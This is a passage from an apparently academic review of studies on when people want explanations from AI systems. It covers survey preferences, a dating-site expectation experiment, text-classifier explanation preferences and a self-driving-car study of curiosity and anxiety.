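The desire for explanations may also vary from person to person. Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025), in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, expected that people with more working memory, the capacity to hold and handle information for a short time, would want more explanations because they can process them more easily. They tested how well 215 adults recruited in Germany remembered which of nine boxes each number had appeared in. Participants then read about three AI systems and rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for them to understand each system's decisions.

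The average score was 7.31 for a system that detects skin cancer, 7.56 for one that sets the price of car insurance and 6.20 for one that arranges a social media feed. The first two systems, which are more consequential, scored significantly higher than the feed but did not differ significantly from each other. If only stakes mattered, the cancer system should have scored higher than the insurance system, because a missed cancer can kill and an expensive policy only costs money. People may feel more able to argue with a price than with a diagnosis, which would also fit the choices that Hunsicker and colleagues observed.

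Working memory had no connection with the ratings. Liebherr and colleagues also used four questions to measure "Intellect", a personality trait. They treat it as a person's opinion of their own mental abilities, so it is at best a rough stand-in for intellectual curiosity. Intellect correlated with the wish for an explanation only in the insurance story, where it accounted for about 2 percent of the variation (r = 0.137). Among six correlations, one of that size could easily occur by chance.

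The ratings for the three systems correlated more strongly with one another (0.31 to 0.45). Some people may want explanations of everything, or some may give high ratings to any survey item. Only nine participants had used an AI skin check and six an AI insurance system, so few could draw on experience.

Hunsicker and colleagues found somewhat clearer differences between people. Those who like to explore technical systems in depth chose transparency more often, while those who generally trust such systems chose accuracy, perhaps because they see less need to check them.

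### Asking for help is not asking why

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had participants make decisions using data on job applicants and let them request AI assistance. Those who scored higher on the Curiosity and Exploration Inventory-II, a questionnaire about curiosity as a lasting trait, requested assistance less often. This result seems to contradict the idea that curious people want explanations.

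But people ask for help when they want to get a decision right and doubt they can do it alone, whereas they ask why when a decision has already been made and they want to know the reasons for it. A curious loan officer might enjoy working out for himself whether an applicant can repay, and so never ask the system for advice, but he might still demand its reasons if its rating surprised him. The confidence ratings support this reading. People with higher curiosity scores were more confident in their decisions, and people who requested assistance were less confident, so requests may have reflected self-doubt more than lack of interest. Cau and Spano found the pattern in an analysis they ran after their main tests, which is another reason to treat it cautiously.

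The questionnaire is also a poor match for the question. *Metrics for Explainable AI* had listed an earlier version among the trait scales that are "barely applicable" to AI explanations. General curiosity may still matter for other kinds of information. Jach, Murayama and Lavelle-Hill (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, found that some curiosity traits, but not all, predict how people differ in their demand for information.

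### Why a yes in a survey is cheap

All the surveys measure stated demand, which can exceed what people need. Users who are offered a particular explanation tend to accept it even if they do not need it and it would slow them down. The software engineering paper *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "why-not mentality", a term from earlier work by Droste and others. Open questions avoid this problem but create another, known as hypothetical bias. When a developer asks people which explanations they would have wanted, people have to imagine a need they may never have felt, and they can guess wrong.

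Keswani and colleagues asked survey participants whether they could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer the human-like AI, and about 87 percent said yes. Because the question asked about any scenario, even people who would want the human-like AI only very rarely could truthfully say yes.

One way to learn when people need explanations is to make them available everywhere in a program and record which ones people open. Deters and colleagues had tried this before, but it requires developers to write every explanation in advance. In their 2025 study, they looked for signs that a program could detect when someone needs an explanation. They asked 66 people to recall times when they had needed an explanation from software they had recently used, and to describe what they did and felt. People most often described going back and forth through menus (44 mentions), and they also cancelled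 tasks or repeated the same action. They reported annoyance 47 times and curiosity 15 times.

Curiosity may still matter for AI decisions despite that ratio, because 99 of the 163 needs that participants described concerned how to operate the software and only 35 concerned why it behaved as it did. A person who cannot find a setting is more likely to be annoyed than curious. The signs are also based on people's memories, and nobody has yet tested how well they work. Even if they work, they would be of limited use for oversight, because a loan officer who accepts a wrong rating without questioning it would not show signs such as clicking back and forth.

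The objection most weakens claims about how much the public wants explanations. Even with an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, many respondents might never open one. It also weakens the finding that people care equally about explanations whether an AI decides or only recommends, because if nearly everyone says explanations are important, a real difference between the groups may not show in the ratings.

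Comparisons between situations are more reliable. Someone who says yes to an explanation because it requires giving nothing up has no obvious reason to rate it higher for parole than for photo albums. The effect of stakes also appeared in two countries and with two different wordings, so we can be fairly confident of its direction. We can't be as confident of its size, because participants in the experiment on importance ratings saw all four versions of each decision and could easily have guessed what the researchers were testing. In the trade-off studies, people had less reason to say yes by default, because getting an explanation meant giving up some accuracy. Results differ on whether people prefer accuracy overall, but many people say they would give up some of it for an explanation in these hypothetical choices. How many say so depends on how much accuracy they would lose and what the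 AI is used for.

Survey answers are least reliable for predicting what individuals will choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people stated for chatbot responses with how they then rated the responses. Stated priorities matched the qualities that people perceived in the responses, but on average hardly matched measurable features of the text, and personal information improved predictions of individual choices only slightly. There could be a similar gap between how much people say they want explanations of decisions and what they choose, which is why later experiments counted clicks or offered people a real choice. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants' bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, and they sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations.

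## When results differ from what was promised: the dating-site experiment

The surveys described so far compared different uses of AI but did not control what respondents expected a system to do. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) controlled expectations by setting up a dating site. They promised users a certain number of matches and then gave some of them more or fewer.

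### Two, five or ten matches

The participants were 227 people in the United States who said they were single. On a fictitious dating site, smartmatch.com, they answered the usual questions about their interests and what they look for in a partner. According to Penn State's news article on the study, *To explain or not?*, participants then read that the site had ten potential matches for them on a "Discover Page" and that it normally gives each user five "Top Picks". Some then saw five Top Picks and a message confirming that this was the usual number. Others saw two or ten, with a message that five was typical but the system had found a different number this time.

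The researchers also varied how much the site explained about its algorithm. Some participants got no explanation, some a concise one and some a detailed one. Each participant was in one of nine conditions, which paired one of the three results with one of the three amounts of explanation. Participants could request more information about their results, then rated how much they trusted the system. The researchers also measured how well participants felt they understood the system.

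The site set people's expectations a few minutes before giving them a different result, and its message pointed out the difference. A loan applicant's expectations are usually vaguer, and banks don't tell her that most people with her income get approved. The experiment therefore tests what happens when people notice that a result is unusual, but it doesn't measure how often they would notice without help.

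S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that users who get fewer matches than expected may think something is wrong with them, while those who get more may think their criteria are too broad. If the Top Picks came from the same ten potential matches, ten picks would also mean that the system had ruled nobody out.

### Why the result might change how much explanation helps

Sun and colleagues drew on two older theories. According to the Expectation Confirmation Model, which comes from consumer research, people judge a product by comparing it with what they expected. A user who gets five matches would be pleased if they expected three but disappointed if they expected ten.

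According to the Heuristic-Systematic Model, which comes from research on persuasion, people sometimes judge a message quickly, by rules of thumb such as "a company that explains itself is honest", and sometimes weigh its content carefully. Careful thought takes effort, so they mainly use it when a quick judgment doesn't leave them confident enough.

Together, the theories suggest that the best amount of explanation depends on the result. A user who gets the promised five matches has no reason to think hard, so a short explanation is enough and a long one is a nuisance. If the system returns two or ten matches instead, the user is less sure what to think of it and can use more detail.

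Higher trust after a detailed explanation would fit this account, but it would not show that users had thought carefully. Users who only skim a long explanation may treat its length as a rule of thumb and assume that a site that explains so much is hiding nothing. Researchers could test whether length or content raises trust by giving some users a long explanation with almost no content. If their trust rose as much as everyone else's, the length of the explanation would account for the increase.

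### What the explanations changed

The paper's abstract and the university's article give different versions of the results:

| Top Picks | Paper's abstract | University's article |
|---|---|---|
| Five, as promised | Concise explanations were more effective | People trusted the system without needing an explanation |
| Ten | Detailed explanations raised trust and perceived understanding | A simple explanation raised trust |
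| Two | Detailed explanations raised trust and perceived understanding | People required a more detailed explanation |

The abstract's and the article's accounts of the five-pick result could both be true, since people may have trusted the system reasonably well without an explanation and slightly more with a short one. Their accounts of the ten-pick result conflict, which affects how to interpret the experiment. If detail helps after both two and ten picks, deviation from the promise seems to matter in either direction. If detail helps only after two, disappointment matters as well. The abstract is probably more reliable because it summarises the paper's own analysis, whereas the article simplifies it for the public.

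The experiment was too small to settle the matter by itself. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each condition had about 25 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large. To show that detail helps more after two picks than after ten, the researchers would have to compare two such differences, which would need to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance.

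An older experiment offers some independent support. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), a system rated texts that people wrote. Some users saw only a rating for the whole document, while others saw feedback on individual words. The word-level feedback made the system seem more accurate to people whose expectations it had strongly violated, but less accurate to people whose expectations it had mostly met (p = 0.022 for the interaction). Users with word-level feedback may have edited their texts until the overall rating looked right, which could complicate this result. Still, both experiments suggest that detail can help after a surprise but can be useless or even harmful otherwise.

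### Trust and the wish to know

According to the university's article, how well the result matched the promise determined both how much users trusted the AI and how much they wanted to know about it. Lead researcher Yuan Sun says in the article that people who got more picks than promised "were curious."

However, the results in the abstract concern trust and perceived understanding, neither of which measures how much people want explanations. A bank could enclose a detailed explanation with every refusal and find that applicants trusted it more, even if none of them had wanted to know. An applicant could also be desperate to read the explanation, learn that her age had counted against her, and trust the bank less. The closest measure of curiosity would be how many people in each condition used the option to request more information. If requests rose after two or ten picks, that would show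 demand for explanations and directly support Sun's comment.

The researchers chose which result and explanation each person saw, so the experiment supports claims about how explanations affect the people who receive them. Detailed explanations can raise trust in a system that has just done something unusual. Liquin and Lombrozo's findings on surprise make it plausible that unusual results also make people want explanations, but that is a separate claim.

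More trust is not necessarily a good result either. The researchers had fixed the number of picks in advance, so any explanation that attributed the number to a matching algorithm was false. Perceived understanding has a similar weakness. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* reports that merely believing they can get an explanation gives people an illusory sense of understanding, which can lead them to rely on an algorithm without good reason. A site could score well on perceived understanding even if nobody opened its explanation.

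Joseph Walther, another of the researchers, suggests a different reason why people want explanations from machines. He points out that asking another person to account for their behaviour is intrusive and can be awkward, whereas people seem unafraid to ask a machine. Someone whose friend set them up with an unsuitable date might not dare to ask what the friend was thinking. If Walther is right, people may ask AI systems about surprises that they wouldn't question a human matchmaker about, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

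### What people want from a text classifier

A more direct way to study demand is to show people a result and ask which explanation they would like, if any. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, did this with scenarios about a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Suppose the program files an article about a football club's debts under business. The researchers distinguish several kinds of explanation that it could give:

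- A factual explanation names the features of the text that led to the result, such as the words "debt" and "creditor".
- A counterfactual explanation covers why the program chose business and not sport, for instance because the article mentions no matches.
- A mechanistic explanation describes how the program's internal workings turn a text into a category.

One group of participants chose from a list, and another answered in their own words. When the program's output was what they expected, most participants wanted no explanation. Those who did want one preferred factual explanations.

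This result contrasts sharply with the surveys in which people rated explanations as important for almost everything. Part of the difference probably comes from the format, because participants could choose "no explanation" as an answer. Part may come from the low stakes, since nobody loses a job or a loan when a program files an article under the wrong heading. The result therefore doesn't show that patients would decline an explanation of a diagnosis they had expected.

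When the output was not what they expected, participants disagreed about what they wanted. Those who chose from a list gave more varied answers, while those who wrote freely leaned slightly towards mechanistic explanations, which describe how the program works inside. The list may have caused some of this difference, because none of its options was called "mechanistic". Riveiro's (2024) slides on the research, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, give the options as factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other information and no explanation. However, only 55 people wrote freely, so the slight preference among them could easily be due to chance.

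The lack of demand for counterfactual explanations fits poorly with the view, reported by Miller, that a why-question always has a foil. Someone who expected "sport" and got "business" has an obvious foil, "sport", and a counterfactual explanation addresses it. In an earlier experiment, *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021), Riveiro and Thill had predicted that such explanations would suit unexpected outputs. They showed 181 people the outputs of a text classifier with either factual or counterfactual explanations. Factual explanations worked well when the output matched people's expectations. When the output was unexpected, neither kind worked well, although the counterfactual explanations seemed to contain some of what people needed.

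A possible reason is that an odd result makes people doubt the whole system. A reader who sees a match report filed under politics may want to know whether the program can sort articles at all, more than why it chose politics over sport. Contrastive explanations may also be harder to follow than the theory assumes. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lists confusion among the drawbacks of counterfactual examples. It also cites an experiment with 1,150 people on a drawing-and-guessing platform, where such examples did not always improve people's opinion of the AI because they exposed its limitations.

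Riveiro now leads a project on fitting explanations to what users expect, with planned case studies of doctors and teachers. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* presents the project as building on earlier work showing that, when a result is unexpected, people want the explanation to address the result they expected. The earlier studies support this less firmly than the description implies. They found that expectations affect whether people want an explanation and which kind, but explanations that addressed the expected result did not satisfy people, and the free answers tended to concern the system's inner workings.

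Both studies also used tasks in which participants had nothing to gain or lose, which is common in the field. Riveiro reports in later slides, *Explainable AI*, that a review of 95 empirical studies found a shortage of realistic experiments. The dating-site experiment was more realistic because single people answered questions about themselves and got a result that seemed to reflect on them.

### Unexpected, unwelcome or mistaken

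Researchers often treat an unexpected result, a bad result and a wrong result as the same thing. The hypotheses for Riveiro and Thill's 2021 experiment equated expected outputs with correct predictions and unexpected outputs with incorrect ones. Riveiro's slides also run together disagreeing with a system and being surprised by it. The three can come apart:

| Case | Did the person expect it? | Is it bad for the person? | Does the person think it is wrong? |
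|---|---|---|---|
| A dating site finds ten picks instead of five | No | Probably not | Not necessarily |
| A dating site finds two picks instead of five | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A program files a match report under politics | No | No | Yes |
| A bank refuses someone who knew her debts were too high | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hiring system again rejects someone who has long thought it unfair | Yes | Yes | Yes |

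The dating-site experiment partly separates surprise from disappointment, because ten picks surprised people without obviously harming them. A site that promised two picks and delivered two would have separated them more fully, because that result would be poor but unsurprising. The experiment also did not test whether people thought the system had made a mistake, and a user can be sad about getting only two picks even if she accepts that only two people suit her.

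In the classifier studies, by contrast, an article in the wrong category is unexpected and mistaken but does the reader no harm, so it is unclear whether people wanted to know how the program worked because it had surprised them or because they thought it was faulty. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* used a design that could help separate these reasons, since a robot may disappoint its owner without making a mistake, for example when it can't reach a shelf. The study's 186 participants watched 16 videos of seven kinds of situation, including successes, errors and tasks that the robot was unable to do.

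The distinction matters because people have a different reason to ask for an explanation in each case. Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people without technical training about AI-assisted decisions in health, safety, finance and education, and had them choose and sort cards showing 12 forms of explanation. Participants' needs depended on whether they wanted to improve the outcome, resolve a disagreement with the AI, detect bias, learn from the system or decide how far to trust it. The study is from 2021 and had participants judge mock-ups, so it is better evidence of the variety of reasons than of how common each one is now.

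Jin and colleagues illustrate how purposes differ with two people who see the same estimate of a house's value. The seller wants to know how to raise the price, and could want this even if the estimate is what she expected. The estate agent wants to know why the estimate differs from the agent's own valuation. A counterfactual example could show the seller a similar house that fetched more because it had a second bathroom. The agent may learn more from recent sales of similar houses, which help to check whether the estimate is right.

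Surprise alone would therefore not account for all of the demand for explanations. For example, an applicant who expected to be rejected might still want an explanation so that she can do better next time.

### Building an explanation around the surprise

Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, assume that people who generally trust a household robot ask it for explanations mainly when it surprises them. If so, the robot and the user must differ in some belief or value. The researchers call this difference "uncommon ground" and propose that the robot's explanation should reveal it.

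Their example is a robot that helps bake a birthday cake and then puts it on the patio. The user asks why. "Because the cake has to stay cool" is true but useless, since the user already knows that and expected the cake to be in the fridge. The useful answer depends on the user. One may not realise that the cake is too big for the fridge, and another may not know that it is cool outside. A third may know both but think that a patio is no place for a cake, and will want to correct the robot.

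To choose between these answers, the robot records how much evidence it has that the user shares each of its beliefs. A fact gets the most support if the user told the robot about it, less if the user has perceived it, and less again if the user has only accepted it before. Rules get support in similar ways, such as when the user has stated or followed them. When the user asks why, the robot looks through the beliefs that led to its decision and reports the one with the least support. If the user has handled the cake and measured the fridge but has not been outside all day, the robot mentions the temperature on the patio.

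The proposal distinguishes surprise from error. The user may be surprised because the robot is wrong, because the user is wrong, or because the two follow different standards of what is proper. This may also explain why people wanted different things from the text classifier, since the same output can surprise two people for different reasons.

Spillner and colleagues have not tested the model on users, and they acknowledge that it may have difficulty when more than one belief lacks support or when a user changes their mind about something they had accepted. They designed the method for systems that reason with explicit facts and rules, though they think it could be extended to machine learning. They accept that explanations in medicine and law may have to be complete or the same for everyone, which would rule out showing each person only what is likely to surprise them.

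Another problem arises when the AI relies on a false assumption that the user shares. Suppose a loan officer wrongly believes that people who change jobs often are bad risks, and the bank's system relies on the same assumption. When the system rejects an applicant for this reason, the officer is not surprised, so he has no reason to ask why. If he asks anyway, the explanation method will leave out the assumption because he has accepted it so many times before.

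## Curiosity against anxiety: the first self-driving-car experiment

A person may be curious about why an AI system surprised her and still dread the answer. Hüholt, Jella Pfeiffer, Pascal Heßler and Hannah Seidler tested which of these feelings better predicts whether people open an explanation. In their first experiment, a self-driving car with failed brakes had to choose between two collisions. For some participants either collision would kill people, and for others it would only damage property, so the first group had more to dread.

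The researchers recruited a representative sample of the US population online and registered their hypotheses in advance. They excluded 65 people who failed attention or comprehension checks or answered carelessly, and analysed the answers of the other 393.

### Pedestrians or traffic cones

Each participant saw one scenario. The researchers took the moral scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. In one, the car can either continue ahead and kill a man, a girl and a female athlete, who are crossing on a red light, or swerve and kill four old men and a boy, who are crossing on green.

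The matching property-damage scenario replaces the people with objects. If the car continues, it hits a tree trunk head-on and a traffic sign and a branch with its side, on a dry road. If it swerves, it hits a concrete column and four traffic cones on a wet road, where it brakes less well. The hardness and height of the objects stand in for the age and gender of the pedestrians, and the state of the road stands in for obeying the traffic light. Hüholt and her co-authors built ten such pairs so that the two kinds of scenario would be about equally complicated. Besides the deaths, the two kinds still differ in that physics determines which collision does more damage, while people disagree about whose life the car should save.

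Participants first said what they would do themselves and then saw what the AI decided. The researchers had trained it on ten million choices from the American part of the Moral Machine data, so in the moral scenarios it tended to decide as most people would. The screen also listed the factors the AI considered, such as the number of pedestrians, their age and gender, and whether they were obeying the law. Participants had to open a longer, optional explanation to see how much each factor counted. In the example above, participants who opened it would read that the old men slightly lowered the value of their group, and that the car would have swerved if the boy had been standing on the other side.

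Just before they chose, participants rated how they felt "at the thought of reading the explanation". Six statements came from a standard anxiety questionnaire, the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, and included "I am worried" and "I feel calm". Another six came from the Melbourne Curiosity Inventory and included "I want to know more" and "I feel inquisitive". Answers ran from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much").

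The researchers later dropped one statement from each set. They removed "I am relaxed" because it nearly duplicated two others, and "I am feeling puzzled" because the statistical model fitted poorly with it included. Losing the statement about puzzlement matters a little, because puzzlement comes closest to Loewenstein's idea of curiosity as an uncomfortable gap in knowledge. The remaining curiosity statements describe something more like keen interest.

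The explanation was free, and participants did not need it for anything later in the study. Everyone waited a minute and a half whether or not they opened it, so declining saved no time.

Hüholt and her co-authors expected the moral scenarios to make people both more curious and more anxious. Curiosity would increase clicks and anxiety would reduce them, so they predicted no overall difference between the two kinds of scenario.

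### Nearly everyone clicked

Participants opened the explanation in 88 percent of the property-damage cases and 85 percent of the moral ones. If the kind of scenario made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in almost half of such experiments (p = 0.465). The true rates may still differ, because with about 200 people in each group, the moral scenarios could have lowered the rate by as much as ten percentage points or raised it by as much as four.

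In total, 340 people clicked and 53 did not (24 in the property-damage group and 29 in the moral group). The evidence about why people decline an explanation therefore comes from only 53 people. There is even less evidence about what makes people want an explanation more, because the click rate had little room to rise, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. An increase in interest that would raise the rate from 50 to 66 percent would raise it only from 88 to 94 percent.

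Several features of the experiment probably raised the click rate. Participants saw a single, unfamiliar scenario, and Hüholt suggests that its novelty made them curious. The questions about their feelings had just made them think about reading the explanation. The fixed wait may also have had an effect, since reading is more pleasant than doing nothing for ninety seconds. None of this applies to a loan officer looking at his fortieth rating of the day, so the high click rate is a poor guide to how often people read explanations at work.

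### Two routes from the scenario to the click

Two groups can click equally often for different reasons. To look for such reasons, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, if a course leads students to study two more hours a week, and each extra hour adds three marks, the course adds six marks (two times three) through the extra studying.

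The first number is how much the moral scenarios changed a feeling. The second is how strongly that feeling was correlated with clicking among people who saw the same kind of scenario and had similar levels of the other feeling.

| Route | Change in the feeling | Link with clicking | Product | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through anxiety | 0.744 | −0.089 | −0.066 | −0.176 to 0.044 |
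| Through curiosity | −0.265 | 0.407 | −0.108 | −0.202 to −0.014 |
| Through neither | | | 0.035 | not significant |
| Total | | | −0.140 | −0.452 to 0.173 |

One unit of either feeling is about one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical participant is from the average. So the moral scenarios raised anxiety by about 0.7 standard deviations, from an average of about 1.7 to 2.3 on the four-point scale. Curiosity fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.17 points.

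The links between clicking and the two traits, curiosity and anxiety, are given on a scale of the underlying tendency to click, because equal steps in that tendency change the chance of clicking less and less as it nears 100%. A person one unit less curious than another was about ten percentage points less likely to open the explanation. For a person one unit more anxious, the difference was only about two points and not statistically significant.

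Multiplying the two steps gives the effect through each route. The moral scenarios made people less curious, which lowered the click rate from 88 to about 86 percent, a small effect whose interval excludes zero. The route through anxiety would have lowered the rate to about 87 percent, but its interval includes zero, so this effect may not exist. The three routes add up to −0.139, which matches the total of −0.140 apart from rounding. That total is the drop from 88 to 85 percent, expressed on the other scale.

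The experiment therefore found no overall difference, as the researchers had predicted, but the estimates did not support their reasoning. They had expected the two routes to have opposite effects on clicks. Both estimated effects were towards fewer clicks, and only the one through curiosity was statistically significant.

### How far to trust the link with curiosity

To calculate how many participants they needed, Hüholt and her co-authors assumed that curiosity and anxiety would be equally strong predictors, with standardised effects of 0.39 and −0.39. The estimates were 0.41 for curiosity and −0.10 for anxiety. Anxiety predicted clicks poorly in this experiment, but the uncertainty around its estimate is wide enough that its true effect could be more than half as strong as that of curiosity.

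The wording of the questionnaires also favoured curiosity, which may explain part of the difference between the two feelings. Someone who agrees with "I want to know more" at the thought of reading an explanation has almost said she will read it, and when she gets the chance seconds later, clicking keeps her behaviour consistent with her answers. Agreeing with "I am worried" doesn't indicate what she will do next.

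The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the scenarios caused the changes in feeling. But they did not assign curiosity, so its link to clicking may not be causal. Participants who try to be helpful may both describe themselves as inquisitive and open whatever the researchers offer. The product of −0.108 is the size of a causal effect only if curiosity also causes clicking. An experiment could test whether it does by raising curiosity directly, for instance by showing half the participants an explanation with its last sentence missing.

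Even as a predictor, curiosity leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. A regression with curiosity, anxiety, the kind of scenario and their combinations had a pseudo-R² of 0.09. This measure is 0 when the predictors do no better than guessing from the overall click rate, and 1 when they predict every choice perfectly. The control variables, which included personal characteristics, did not together predict who clicked. For example, the researchers asked whether participants would rather watch a dentist's every movement or do puzzles in their heads, which is meant to separate people who seek out threatening information from people who distract themselves.

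A study with a more demanding measure supports the link with curiosity. In *Curiosity is linked to information seeking in the moral domain*, Acierno, Liang and colleagues (2025) described to participants real actions by well-known people that had one good and one bad outcome. For example, the singer Akon's energy initiative helped authoritarian regimes but started renewable energy projects in Africa. Participants could then click on up to 100 figures, one at a time, to see how other people had judged the action. Each click took at least three seconds. People who had said they were more curious clicked on more figures in both experiments, which had 525 and 544 participants.

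The participants looked up opinions rather than explanations, and the study did not manipulate their curiosity either. But curiosity predicted how many opinions they looked up when looking took time, and this count could show differences that a single effortless click would hide. However, more curious participants were no more likely to change their own moral judgment. This is a reason for caution about oversight, because a curious person may read a great deal and still approve the same decision as before.

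### Anxiety when nobody dies

The overall link between anxiety and clicking was weak, but it differed between the two groups. When Hüholt and her co-authors analysed them separately, more anxious people clicked less in the property-damage scenarios (−0.300), while anxiety made no detectable difference in the moral scenarios (0.070). In a simpler regression, each additional point of anxiety on the four-point scale roughly halved the odds of clicking in the property-damage scenarios. The avoidance that the theory predicts therefore appeared only in the scenarios that gave people less reason to be anxious.

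The dissertation reports p < 0.001 for the difference between −0.300 and 0.070, which would make it one of the best-supported results in the experiment, but other figures in the same analysis contradict this. A joint test of whether anxiety, curiosity or both worked differently in the two groups gave p = 0.036, with a test statistic of 6.61. If this one difference had p < 0.001, that statistic would have been above 10.8. The confidence intervals around the two estimates imply a p-value of about 0.034, and the simpler regression, which the researchers had registered in advance, gave 0.046.

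The p-value for curiosity looks too small as well. The dissertation gives 0.084 for the difference between the groups, but the confidence intervals imply about 0.29 and the regression gave 0.252. So there is no good evidence that curiosity worked differently in the two kinds of scenario, and only borderline evidence that anxiety did. Only 24 people in the property-damage group declined the explanation, so the result could have disappeared if a few people had chosen differently.

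If the difference is real, involvement may help explain it. Hüholt suggests that anxiety in the moral scenarios may partly reflect involvement. A person who feels tense about the death of a child is taking the scenario seriously, and so may want to know the reasons. One of the additional analyses fits this idea, because more anxious people also tended to be more curious. In the property-damage scenarios there was little to be frightened of, so a participant who reported feeling neither calm nor content may just have been irritated with the task, which would also make her less likely to read on. Both suggestions are guesses, because the experiment did not ask people why they felt as they did.

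Participants' low anxiety further limits the result. Even the moral group averaged only 2.3, a little above "somewhat". The pedestrians were imaginary, and participants were neither responsible for the decision nor affected by it. A worried patient or a passenger in the car would have more reason to avoid an explanation and may behave differently.

### Why the deaths made people less curious

The fall in curiosity is the most puzzling result. Hüholt and her co-authors had predicted a rise, because the moral scenarios involve higher stakes and harder trade-offs. That prediction fits the surveys described earlier, in which people called explanations more important when more was at stake.

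Part of the answer lies in how often participants agreed with the AI. In the moral scenarios, 71 percent had made the same choice as the AI, which is unsurprising given that the researchers had trained it on popular opinion. In the property-damage scenarios, only 43.5 percent had. The table combines the averages and click rates from the researchers' additional analyses. (The dissertation puts the last group at 50 people, but its percentages imply 56.)

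| Scenario and AI's decision | People | Curiosity (1–4) | Anxiety (1–4) | Opened the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage, AI agreed with participant | 87 | 2.55 | 1.69 | 84% |
| Property damage, AI disagreed | 113 | 3.06 | 1.75 | 91% |
| Deaths, AI agreed | 137 | 2.68 | 2.25 | 88% |
| Deaths, AI disagreed | 56 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 77% |

People were especially curious when the AI disagreed with them about property damage, and the other three groups were much alike. Disagreement therefore made people more curious when the AI was choosing between a tree trunk and a concrete column, but not when it was choosing who would die. The property-damage scenarios also produced more disagreement, which raised their average curiosity. The difference in curiosity between the two kinds of scenario was 0.17 points, but it would have been only 0.03 if 71 percent of people had agreed with the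 AI in both, and 0.19 if 43.5 percent had. It is therefore misleading to say that moral decisions make people less curious.

Hüholt suggests that moral disagreement creates tension, which people escape by losing interest in the explanation. Avoidance would then show up as low curiosity instead of high anxiety. The data are consistent with this interpretation but don't establish it. Among people who saw the moral scenarios, those who disagreed with the AI were about as curious as those who agreed, so the tension must have cancelled out the extra curiosity that disagreement would otherwise have caused if the interpretation is right.

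Participants may instead have been less curious because there was less to learn. Liquin and Lombrozo found that people are curious mainly when they expect to learn something from an answer. A participant who disagrees with the AI about a concrete column may have misjudged the physics, and an explanation could correct her mistake. If she disagrees about whether to save three people or five, she may suspect that the AI just weighs lives differently, and she has already read on the screen that it counts age, gender and obedience to the law. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from Hüholt's, because low expectations and self-protection both lead to low curiosity ratings.

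People may also feel surer of their moral judgments, which would leave a smaller gap in their knowledge. Acierno and colleagues asked participants to estimate how other people would judge each action, and the less confident they were, the more opinions they looked up. But in the next study, curiosity ratings rose with confidence, so the evidence is mixed.

### Curiosity about bad people

The fall in curiosity seems to conflict with research on the appeal of wrongdoing. Wylie and Gantman (2023), in *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others*, report five experiments with 2,429 participants. The first examined the most popular programmes on Netflix. Americans had spent more hours watching programmes whose main character viewers considered more immoral, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.13 between the character's goodness and hours watched).

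In the next experiment, 305 people made ten choices each, picking one of four strangers to read about. They knew only each stranger's name and whether earlier participants had supposedly rated that person as morally good, bad, ambiguous or average. They chose good and bad people most often and average people least often. They then rated their curiosity about the person they had picked on a seven-point scale. Ratings were 1.24 points higher for bad people than for average people, 0.89 higher for ambiguous people and 0.42 higher for good people. An experiment with 606 other people, who chose between two strangers at a time, gave similar results. In both experiments, people who were more confident that they could guess what the stranger was like were somewhat more curious.

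Wylie and Gantman then let 239 people choose between seeing a stranger's face and learning what the stranger had done. The odds of choosing the deeds were about 2.5 times as high for bad people as for good ones. The researchers describe this as a wish to know why bad people act as they do. But the descriptions mostly listed actions, such as feeding flood victims or kicking a dog, so they satisfied an interest in what had happened at least as much as in why. *Age‐related changes in information‐seeking behavior about morally relevant events* offers more direct evidence of curiosity about reasons. Adults and children aged seven to nine were more curious about why people had done something wrong than about why they had been kind, by 0.52 to 0.63 standard deviations.

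These results conflict with Hüholt's less than they seem to, because they come from comparing bad people with good or average ones, whereas Hüholt compared a moral decision with a technical one. Wylie and Gantman's last experiment is closer to hers. They asked 391 people to choose between a morally ambiguous person and an artist whose work divided opinion. Over ten rounds, people chose the morally ambiguous person more often, but they did not rate themselves more curious about that person. Hüholt's experiment had only one round, and in the first round of this one people even leaned slightly towards the artist (p = 0.06).

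The AI was also unlikely to arouse this kind of curiosity. Wylie and Gantman argue that people want to understand minds that differ from their own, and a program that copies the majority's choices is close to morally average, the type their participants found least interesting. But if that fully explained the result, people whose moral choice differed from the AI's should have found it more interesting than people who chose the same, and they did not. Perhaps participants did not think the program had a mind or motives. A direct test would be to show people the same deadly decision, telling half that a human driver made it and half that an AI did.

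### The people who disagreed and did not look

The last row of the table of scenarios matters most for oversight. When the AI made a deadly choice that participants would not have made, 77 percent opened the explanation, compared with 91 percent when the choice they disagreed with was about property. If this difference is real, people are less likely to look at an AI's reasons in the cases where someone should check them.

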